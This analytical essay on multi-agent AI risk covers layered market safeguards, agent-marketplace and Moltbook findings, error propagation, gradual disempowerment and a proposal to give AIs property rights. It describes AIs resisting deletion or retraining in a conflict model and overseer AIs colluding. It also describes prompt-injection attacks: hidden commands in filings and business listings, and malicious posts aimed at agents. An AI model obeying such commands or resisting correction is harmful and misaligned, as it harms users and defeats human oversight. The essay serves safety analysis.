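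The network could include people and still count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's services model as a precedent, but they worry most about networks that nobody planned.

A group of agents can act as one, much as a company does, and could become dominant even if each member is weak. Choosing a network of AIs over a single dominant one therefore doesn't guarantee that power stays divided.

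### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they propose four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make safe behaviour pay and limit damage | Insulation, verified identities, reputation, deposits, permanent records, automatic halts |
| Safety of each agent | Set a minimum standard for entry | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, alignment, a separate sandbox |
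| Monitoring | Catch what the rules miss | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, simulated attacks, tools for investigating incidents |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Legal liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

Insulation means separating the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and humans would check consequential actions before they took effect. For audits, a tamper-proof log would record what each agent did and why, so investigators could trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents.

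A reputation system would block agents that broke the rules. Agents taking on risky work would also have to deposit a bond, which they would lose if they behaved maliciously or negligently. The bond has to be larger when cheating is less likely to be caught. If an agent can gain $500 by cheating and overseers catch a quarter of cheats, the bond has to be more than $2,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. If they catch one in 20, it has to be more than $10,000.

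The proposal would tax agents for the harm they cause others. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a high fee, because the copies would make searches slower and less accurate for other users. An agent that added new, verifiable information would pay little.

The four layers, like a panel of AI reviewers, work best if they fail for different reasons. But several of them rely on the same identities and records, so an attacker who falsified those could get past more than one layer. Protecting the records may do more good than adding a fifth layer.

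### One transaction from start to finish

Suppose an investment fund asks Agent A for a report on a shipping company. All four agents in the earlier example need certificates to enter the market, and each has an identity linked to a legal owner. Agent A chooses the other three partly by reputation, and they deposit their bonds.

Agent B fetches the company's filings through an approved gateway and hands them to Agent C. One document contains a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to double the revenue figure. The market's filter should remove the instruction, and Agent C should recognise the trick if the filter fails. Even if Agent C is fooled, it has permission only to read documents, so the attacker can't use it to move the fund's money.

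If Agent C passes on the false figure, Agent D will produce a careful analysis that treats the company as twice its real size. A contract written in software releases the payment only if the work meets the agreed terms. Because ordinary software can't judge the quality of a report, a separate AI has to judge it, and attackers might manipulate that AI too.

The fund's own agent now prepares to buy $1 million of shares. A person must approve the purchase because it affects the world outside the market. If that person also misses the error, investigators can use the log to trace the figure to the filing. Agent C's owner may lose the bond, an insurer may compensate the fund, and a court can settle any remaining liability. If hundreds of agents had read the same filing and started buying at once, an automatic circuit breaker could have slowed or stopped them.

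Much of this system does not exist yet, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Existing agent networks mostly show what happens without it.

### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University tested how AI agents shop when the sellers are AI agents too. Their market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Customers' agents could search, send messages, receive offers and pay, but there were no reviews or refunds.

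In the experiment, an order had value only if it met all of the customer's requests. If the requested dishes usually cost $20 in total, such an order was worth twice that, or $40, so a customer who paid $18 gained $22. A customer who paid $15 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating got an order worth nothing and lost $15.

When given the three best matches for each request, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total benefit. With an ordinary search tool, agents did worse when they had more results to choose from. As the number rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

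Some businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents by making up awards or satisfied customers, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that hid commands. A certificate of resistance to manipulation would therefore have given customers useful information about these agents.

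Even the agents that resisted manipulation had a strong bias towards the first offer. When three identical businesses made offers, the agents chose the first 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business in this market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food, and could lose a sale by pausing for a safety check.

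Better market rules might fix this. If the market collected offers for a minute and released them together, the agents might compare them more fairly, since the more capable models showed little preference for whichever business came first in a list of search results. Newer models might also be more patient than those in the experiment, which date from 2025 or earlier. The agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment can't show whether dishonest businesses would eventually lose their customers.

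### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. People set up the agents, which then read, posted and replied through software. By March 29, the site reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and call for the end of humanity, and screenshots of these posts spread around the world.

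The number of independent participants was much smaller than it looked. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reported that only about 185,000 agents, or 12%, had posted or commented when its data were collected. The site also had no way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post.

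Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were involved. Agents normally ran on a schedule, every four hours or more, so long runs of evenly spaced posts suggest automation. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and treated scores above 1 as signs of human influence.

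Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. The method is indirect, since a person can schedule regular posts and a software fault can make an agent post irregularly. Li found some support for the method when a 44-hour shutdown forced owners to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 36.9% overall. But promotional content did not predict which accounts had irregular timing.

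Wiz found a key in Moltbook's public code that gave anyone full access to the site's database. An outsider could impersonate any agent, edit any post, and read private messages, some of which contained passwords for other services. Moltbook fixed the last of these flaws a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. In a regulated market, a similar mistake could compromise the identity checks, the reputation system and the records at once.

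Some users were already trying to exploit the agents. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from the first weeks and judged 18.3% harmful. Most of these fell into a broad "manipulative" category that probably included some innocent posts. The figure for malicious posts, 1.48%, is more reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts that the software had flagged. The malicious posts included attempts to steal passwords, install untrusted programs and route an agent's messages through an attacker's computer.

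If the 1.48% of posts that were malicious were spread evenly, an agent that read 100 posts would have a 77% chance (1 − 0.9852¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. 10a Labs did not measure how often agents obeyed malicious posts. The danger depends on what an agent can do, and the software that many Moltbook agents used could let them access their owners' files and run commands on their owners' computers.

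A few accounts could also drown out the rest. In one minute on January 31, a single spam campaign published 4,999 posts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny taxes on interactions between agents to discourage this, but at one cent per post the spammers would have paid only $50. A limit on posts per minute would have worked better. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments and their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened, so even fairly basic enforcement can help.

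People were heavily involved in Moltbook, so it is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone. It is better evidence of how a few people can use an open network to reach large numbers of agents.

### How errors spread between agents

Agents can also mislead one another without anyone intending it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the same questions from each new version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to below 60% after the eighth rewrite.

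A fall from 96% to 60% over eight rewrites means losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. A single editor might consider that acceptable. If a check at each step halved the loss, about 76% of the answers would still be right after eight rewrites.

Gemini 3.0 Flash, a newer model than GPT-3.5, also lost information. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story through chains of 100 copies of the model. On average, only 8.8 of the story's 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names tended to last, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared. Human readers still found text from such chains more credible than the originals.

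This is partly because each copy was instructed to pass on the "important parts". Leaving out a percentage is also less serious than inventing one. But if a copy leaves out that an estimate was uncertain, the next agent may treat a guess as a fact.

False claims can keep circulating even when agents stop endorsing them. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) compared AI writers who worked from each other's articles with writers who received outside accounts. In the final round, seven more of the 96 articles in the first group contained the complete false claim, but eight fewer endorsed it. Some writers had begun to report it as something other people said. The tamper-proof log would help if agents used it to find the original source instead of relying on the latest summary.

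Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. If each infected agent infects one more in every round, the number infected doubles each round and passes a million after 20 rounds. After ten rounds, only 1,024 agents are infected, about 0.1% of the network. A circuit breaker that stopped the spread at that point would protect nearly all the agents, but it would have to recognise the attack while so few were infected.

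### Harm from agents that do their jobs

Certifying every agent would not prevent harms that arise from how agents interact. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, opens with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco. Three competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and other programs raise prices because demand looks high. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner.

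For example, suppose the services hold two tables for every party and abandon one at the last minute. A restaurant with 60 tables takes 60 bookings, but only 30 parties arrive. The next week it accepts 120 bookings to fill the room. If the services have meanwhile begun to abandon fewer bookings and 90 parties arrive, 30 of them have nowhere to sit. Each program served its own customers as instructed, and testing any one program alone might have found nothing wrong.

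Trivedi and colleagues blame the way developers train AI. In the standard mathematical model, an agent takes an action, and fixed probabilities that don't depend on its general strategy determine what happens next. But once many people use the agent, customers, companies and other AIs notice its strategy and change theirs. The more aggressively the agent exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it. For example, a booking service trained on last year's data might learn that tables become free at 5 p.m. When every service starts booking tables at that time, restaurants change their rules and the pattern disappears.

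They call an AI trained on the assumption of a fixed world "solipsistic" and argue that making it more intelligent is unlikely to make it cooperative. No amount of past data can show how people will respond to a system that has never existed. They recommend testing AIs among other agents that adapt to them, and designing the surrounding rules at the same time.

A market rule could prevent much of the trouble with the restaurants. If the service had to put down a $10 deposit for every booking and lost it when nobody came, a phantom booking would be worthwhile only if the extra certainty was worth more than $10 to the customer. Tomašev and colleagues propose this kind of charge for harms to others, and introducing it would not require retraining the agents.

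Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competition produces cooperation without such rules when the same parties meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish bad behaviour. These conditions also helped in the laboratory games. But AI agents often deal with strangers through intermediaries, and their owners can relaunch an agent with a bad reputation under a new name. Verified identities would make this kind of relaunch harder.

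Another objection is that many interacting systems can fail in more ways than a single well-aligned one. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a single AI would still have to deal with people and institutions that react to it, and that nothing could make up for a subtle flaw in its alignment. This is a good argument against training an AI in isolation, but a less convincing one for a network, because a dominant AI could prevent people from reacting in ways that conflicted with its goals, which is a different danger from the one in the restaurant example.

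### Who pays for the checks

Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Suppose an unchecked agent charges $1.00 for a task and has a 1% chance of making an error that costs $50. Checks raise the price to $1.10 and reduce the chance of that error to 0.2%.

| Cost per task | Unchecked agent | Checked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.00 | $1.10 |
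| Expected damage from errors | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Total cost to everyone | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| Cost to a buyer who bears a fifth of the damage | $1.10 | $1.12 |

The checked agent is better for society, but this buyer saves 2 cents by choosing the unchecked one.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and hope that certified agents could charge more. A certificate helps buyers who would suffer the damage themselves but can't tell which agents are safe. It does little if most of the damage falls on other people, as in the table. A tax equal to that outside damage would add 40 cents to the cost of the unchecked agent and 8 cents to the checked one, which would make the checked agent cheaper for the buyer as well. But the tax has to reflect the risk, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

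Insurers could estimate some of these risks and charge careless owners more. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that private insurers may be unable to cover system-wide damage caused by AI close to AGI. Even for smaller risks, regulators would first have to require standard incident reports and records that insurers could audit.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) suggests building the checks into the shared infrastructure so that no agent gains by skipping them. Ruan's employer, the NetX Foundation, is developing such a system with its own digital token, so it has a stake in the proposal. The approach could remove the disadvantage for careful agents within one market. Buyers might still move to a cheaper market with no checks, especially if their agents keep taking the first offer that arrives.

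### How much insulation is worth having

An agent that can't affect anything outside its market is fairly safe but not very useful. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, because every connection that lets agents do valuable work also gives a dangerous network a possible way out. They reject complete insulation as impractical and prefer a market with a limited number of monitored connections. They would start with narrow uses and find out which connections are safe before allowing more.

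Human approval is the main safeguard at those connections, and it doesn't scale well. At one minute per post, a person working eight-hour days would need more than ten days to check the 4,999 posts that Moltbook's busiest spam campaign published within a minute. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents could overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers, and suggest that certified AI overseers could help. The market would then depend on AIs to check one another, and those AIs could share the same errors or collude.

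A more realistic arrangement might reserve human approval for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as large payments, so that people have time to review each one properly. But many small actions would then go unchecked, and these can add up to a serious failure, as in the restaurant example.

### Who enforces the rules

Somebody has to run the register of identities, hold the bonds and decide when to halt the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take control of these central functions and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They say the governors must "remain accountable and incorruptible" but don't explain how to achieve this.

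The proposal includes some ways to divide power. Several independent bodies could have authority to investigate and intervene, and licensed private auditors could compete to certify agents. But an agent's owner would prefer the most lenient auditor. A regulator could make auditors pay for damage caused by agents they had certified, though only if investigators could trace the cause.

Secrecy is another problem. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, since agents would otherwise stay just below the limit. But Trivedi and colleagues argue that people accept rules only if they can understand and challenge decisions made under them. An overseer could publish the rules and the reasons for each intervention while keeping the numerical limits secret, much as tax authorities don't reveal exactly what prompts an audit. But outsiders who can't inspect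 those limits will find it harder to tell whether the overseer applies them fairly.

The rules also have to apply to agents whose owners don't want to follow them. Anyone can start another Moltbook, perhaps in a country with no such rules, so Tomašev and colleagues call for international standards that leave no safe havens. An enforcer with that much reach might itself become a singleton. A weaker one could still exclude dangerous agents from banks, cloud computing and reputable markets, denying them much of what they need to grow. Exclusion works only while the agents depend on those services, so Tomašev and colleagues also want to tax or limit any group that accumulates too much computing power, before the group can resist the enforcer.

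## The gradual disempowerment argument and the place of humans

Rules that keep AI agents honest with one another could still leave people with no part in the market. A cooperating network protects humans only if they are included in it, and until now people have been included in cooperation largely because others needed their work, taxes and consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need step by step, even if no AI ever seized power or disobeyed its owner.

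### How people could lose influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people. A company has to pay its workers, who spend their wages on what they want, so production follows human wants without anyone planning it. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

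When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of the American economy, and labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. An AI that can do almost any mental work leaves them few tasks to move to. Companies would face pressure to replace staff because they can copy an AI and run it day and night, and because the law taxes and regulates human labour far more heavily than AI. Employers and workers would also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to replace, which would make the replacement happen sooner.

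Wages might give no warning. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

People could also grow richer while losing control, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth, and automated companies that no person controls own the other 10%. People spend some of their returns, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the companies reinvest everything and grow by 10%. After 50 years, people are 11 times as rich as before but own only 47% of the total. Disempowerment becomes absolute if the companies then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities.

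Governments have similar reasons to look after their citizens. Even a dictatorship has a reason to educate its people, because it needs their taxes. It also needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If workers pay 80% of a country's taxes, a general strike threatens most of the government's revenue. The government could wait for the strike to end if AI companies paid 95% of taxes and AI systems did the policing.

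The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and be less responsive to everyone else. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share much of the oil money with citizens but give them little say. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose income. Norway remained democratic after growing rich on oil, but it had been a democracy for decades before it found any.

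In culture, the spread of harmful ideas has always been limited because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. AIs that write, recommend and read most of the world's material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, the volatile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

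*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this process to individual users. A team of people and AI might produce work that reflects the people's values less well than work they would have done alone. If the team is faster or cheaper, its work will still displace work done by people alone, and more of what a society produces will drift away from what its members value.

A healthy system may not be able to correct a failing one. For example, if governments taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

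### Automated firms that trade with one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story about companies in a March 2021 LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Managers discover that software for recommending business decisions can do most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another because they can agree on a deal faster than any human. They replace their staff, with generous severance pay, and sell people an abundance of cheap goods.

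Regulators cannot follow what these companies are doing, and courts find no harm to consumers while prices are low. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of losing the companies' business, but the ending stays the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Competition similarly keeps the process going, so fixing or closing one company may achieve little if another takes its place.

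A critic in the comments asked why profits would stop reaching shareholders if each company's AI was loyal to them. The reply was that a loyal AI would at first check its decisions with the board. But checking takes time, and a board whose rivals had stopped checking would tell its own AI to stop as well. All the boards might want everyone to slow down, but none could do it alone without falling behind. Small errors would then accumulate. If each unchecked decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, and nobody corrected the errors, only 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions.

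The critic also thought that a rich economy could support its humans at almost no cost, so a company that did so would lose little ground to its competitors. The reply accepted this for the long run, but not for the early years, when a company that cared only about growth might quickly overtake the rest. Critch's story explains well how owners could lose control, but it is less convincing about why many capable AIs, whose owners all dislike the result, would fail to negotiate a way out. In the CoopEval experiments, language models usually cooperated once they could sign enforceable contracts.

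Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. This is a personal judgement that can't be calculated from the scenario itself.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that societies rarely slide towards catastrophe without resisting. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes disempowerment worse, but people also form movements, elect different governments and refuse to use new technology. Their expectations alone can change events, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the AI arrives.

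This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but an upheaval might not give people more influence. Resistance also works best while people still have something to withhold. Strikes can force concessions when the economy needs workers, but may go unnoticed after automation. So people would have to act while wages were still rising and the harm was hard to see.

Evidence from 2026 does not show whether the process has begun. AI agents already do much of the research work at OpenAI, but an AI company is not typical of the economy. Labour's share of national income is a better measure, but it could fall for other reasons, such as unusually high profits during an investment boom. A stable share would not be very reassuring if wages stay steady until shortly before they collapse.

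Public influence over AI policy is even harder to measure. The year's most specific plan for slowing AI came from the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies it would restrain. That could mean the public has little say, or that companies expect voters to demand rules and want to help write them.

### Whether voluntary exchange protects the weaker party

The Foresight Institute is much more hopeful. Its book *Gaming the Future* describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, because it lets people with different goals and knowledge help one another. Voluntary exchange tends to leave both sides better off by their own standards, and over time more and more people have come to benefit from it. The book recommends extending the same arrangements to AIs, arguing that people need not worry much about AIs' goals if AIs can get what they want only through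 voluntary cooperation.

One reply was that voluntary exchange has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, yet they have no place in the human economy and have lost much of their forest to it. The Foresight Institute anticipates this kind of objection. It blames the mistreatment of animals on the lack of any voluntary framework between species, and argues that humans have a chance to set up such a framework with AIs because humans are the ones making them. Humans also start with the property, the courts and the off switches, which orangutans never had. But this advantage is temporary, so the framework would have to keep working after humans lose it.

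Another critic compared people's future position to that of cats. Cats have trained humans to feed them, stroke them and take them to the vet. But humans also spay cats, through vets and social pressure that cats can't influence. People might likewise live comfortably among AIs but have no say over the decisions that matter most.

The same critic's example of the Amish is more encouraging. They avoid large organisations and much modern technology, but they can negotiate lower medical fees because they credibly promise not to sue. Their communities are thriving in North America, but those in Europe failed to preserve their culture, so a small group's safety may depend heavily on the society around it.

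Colonial history suggests that rivalry among the strong doesn't reliably protect the weak. One commenter imagined an adviser to a Native American tribe who saw the European nations constantly at war and recommended signing treaties and relying on the balance of power. The advice would have been disastrous, because the Europeans divided up much of the world between them and often excluded their local allies. Yudkowsky expects AIs to exclude humans from their bargains in a similar way. Some weaker states did escape colonization, such as Siam, which stayed independent partly because it was a useful buffer between British and French territory. This protection depended on both powers continuing to want a buffer.

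AIs may also be better than people at making credible promises. Two programs that can read each other's code could verify that each will keep its side of a bargain, which humans cannot prove about themselves. The Foresight Institute itself warns that AIs might use this ability to cooperate more closely with one another than with humans.

It is also unclear what counts as voluntary. Computers give off heat, and enough of them could make the Earth too hot for people without any AI forcing anyone into a trade. And people sometimes agree to things that are bad for them, as many GPT-4o users did when they rewarded its flattery.

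### What comparative advantage guarantees

Optimists often answer that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour away from her clients would cost her $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. The economist Noah Smith has argued that it could keep human labour valuable, because very capable AIs would have better things to do than the work they left to people.

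The principle implies that both sides gain from trade, but not how much. Suppose an AI makes 100 units of a product an hour and rents for $0.10 an hour. Each unit then costs a tenth of a cent. A person who makes one unit an hour can therefore earn at most a tenth of a cent an hour, or $2 for a working year of 2,000 hours. An employer might still hire this person, and both would gain, but the person couldn't live on the wage.

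More generally, the highest wage an employer will pay is the AI's rental price multiplied by the person's output and divided by the AI's output. In the table, the AI is always 100 times as productive as the person, and only the rent changes.

| AI rental price per hour | Highest hourly wage | Pay for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.001 | $2 |
| $10 | $0.10 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $20,000 |

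Scarce computing power could produce the bottom row. If there were too few chips to run all the AIs people wanted, and each AI could earn $1,000 an hour in research, renting one for simpler work would also cost $1,000 an hour. Smith's argument works in that case. But unlike the lawyer, whose hours are limited, an AI can copy itself and work in parallel, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Unless something keeps chips or electricity scarce, manufacturers will build more chips until the rent falls.

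A tiny wage would matter less if everything else became equally cheap. The person in the example can still buy one unit with an hour's pay. If the units are loaves of bread, someone who bakes one loaf an hour doesn't have to go hungry. But people also need land, water and energy, which AI companies want too. If a company will pay $5,000 a year for the land that feeds one person, someone who earns $2 a year cannot outbid it. Scarce electricity could therefore raise wages by making AI expensive, but also raise the cost of living.

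Income from owning AIs can make up for low wages. An AI that rents for $0.10 an hour brings in $876 a year if it runs all the time, before electricity and repairs. That is over 400 times what full-time work would pay, and owning 20 would bring in $17,520. But most people own little capital, and owners can also lose their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

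That leaves law and votes, which don't depend on how productive people are. A majority could vote to tax AI companies heavily and pay every citizen an income, or to reserve farmland for food. This protection is strong as long as governments obey elections, but the example of the rentier states makes it uncertain whether they would keep obeying citizens they no longer needed.

### Giving AIs contract and property rights

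Salib and Goldstein propose using trade to keep peace between humans and AIs. They consider AIs whose goals differ somewhat from ours and that are strong enough to threaten humans but not certain to win a war. The law currently treats an AI as its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it at will. An AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to strike first, and humans who understand this have a reason to do the same. The threat of punishment does little to deter the AI, since it already expects to be deleted.

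Their model of this conflict is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans keep the peace | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that promising not to switch AIs off would not solve this, because humans could not convincingly guarantee that they would keep the promise as AIs became more capable. A peace treaty has the same weakness, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

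"AI Rights for Human Safety" recommends giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans could then, for example, trade computing power to an AI for a new medicine. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. In the paper's model, every exchange is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

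The result holds only if the AI is very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 3/0.001 = 3,000 points, and attacking remains the better choice. Attacking stops being the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. The same calculation applies if there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that the AI stops needing humans.

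Peace also requires trust, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 points in total, a side expects to do better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000 points, a one-in-six chance is enough. So contract rights make peace possible in this model but don't guarantee it, and more valuable trade makes peace easier to reach.

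Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people in these studies had roughly equal abilities, and neither side could manufacture replacements for the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if humans have nothing left to offer. AIs might buy land and other resources from people for a time, but that reason for peace would end once people had sold them.

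The proposal also conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion to restrict AIs' ownership of assets. An AI with property can save, invest and outbid people for land, which is how disempowerment proceeds in their account. Corporations are also a somewhat worrying precedent, since companies in America can use their legal rights to fund political campaigns.

The two proposals address different dangers. Property rights give an AI a reason not to start a war now, but may help it to displace people later. They also let fines and damages deter an AI that would otherwise have nothing to lose. A compromise might let AIs make contracts and keep modest earnings while taxing their large holdings and banning them from politics. That would preserve part of the incentive for peace, though the incentive would be weaker for an AI that expected the limits to tighten.

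### Other ways to keep people in the system

Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring the problem. Governments could track how much of GDP goes to AI, how many major company decisions AIs make, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. They could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to support work done by people.

The more these measures cost, the more companies will try to avoid them. A country that adopts them alone may also become poorer and weaker than its rivals, so the most powerful states could end up as those whose citizens have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI as temporary measures and want countries to coordinate them. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

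*Position* recommends passing taxes on AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The advice about timing is sound even if the comparison with oil states is imperfect. Voters who still pay most of the taxes and do most of the work are much better placed to win lasting rights to a share of AI's profits than voters who already depend on those profits. A later government could still repeal those rights, so people would need to keep some power to defend them.

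More ambitiously, AI delegates could negotiate and lobby on people's behalf, which might let ordinary citizens keep up with faster institutions. But the delegates would have to represent their users faithfully and refuse to collude with one another. People who couldn't follow the negotiations would find it hard to tell whether the delegates were doing this.

### Whether a singleton would protect people better

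A singleton would remove much of the pressure that drives gradual disempowerment. Companies in Critch's story automate because their rivals do, and governments have the same reason to hand over their armies and administration to AI. A singleton could reserve land for people and slow automation without the risk of a competitor overtaking it. Critch suggests that runaway production is more likely with several powers than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

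But a singleton would need people even less than a network would. Rival governments and companies may compete for workers, customers and allies as long as humans have something to offer. A singleton would have no rivals, and citizens who disliked it would have nowhere else to go. Their welfare would depend entirely on its goals and on whoever controlled it, including any small group that had used the project to seize power.

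Even a bad ruler might be better than a process that ends in extinction. The critic who compared people to cats would much rather live under an AI dictator that reflected Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead, since all humans have many goals in common. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI dictator that reflected nobody's goals, which is the outcome Yudkowsky feared.

The strongest argument for a singleton is that it could restrain competition, but an international agreement could do that without putting one AI in charge of everything. The agreement could limit how quickly companies and governments replace people in particular roles, such as those in armies and courts, and leave the rest to the market. It would have to bind the major powers while people still had the votes and economic influence to insist on it.
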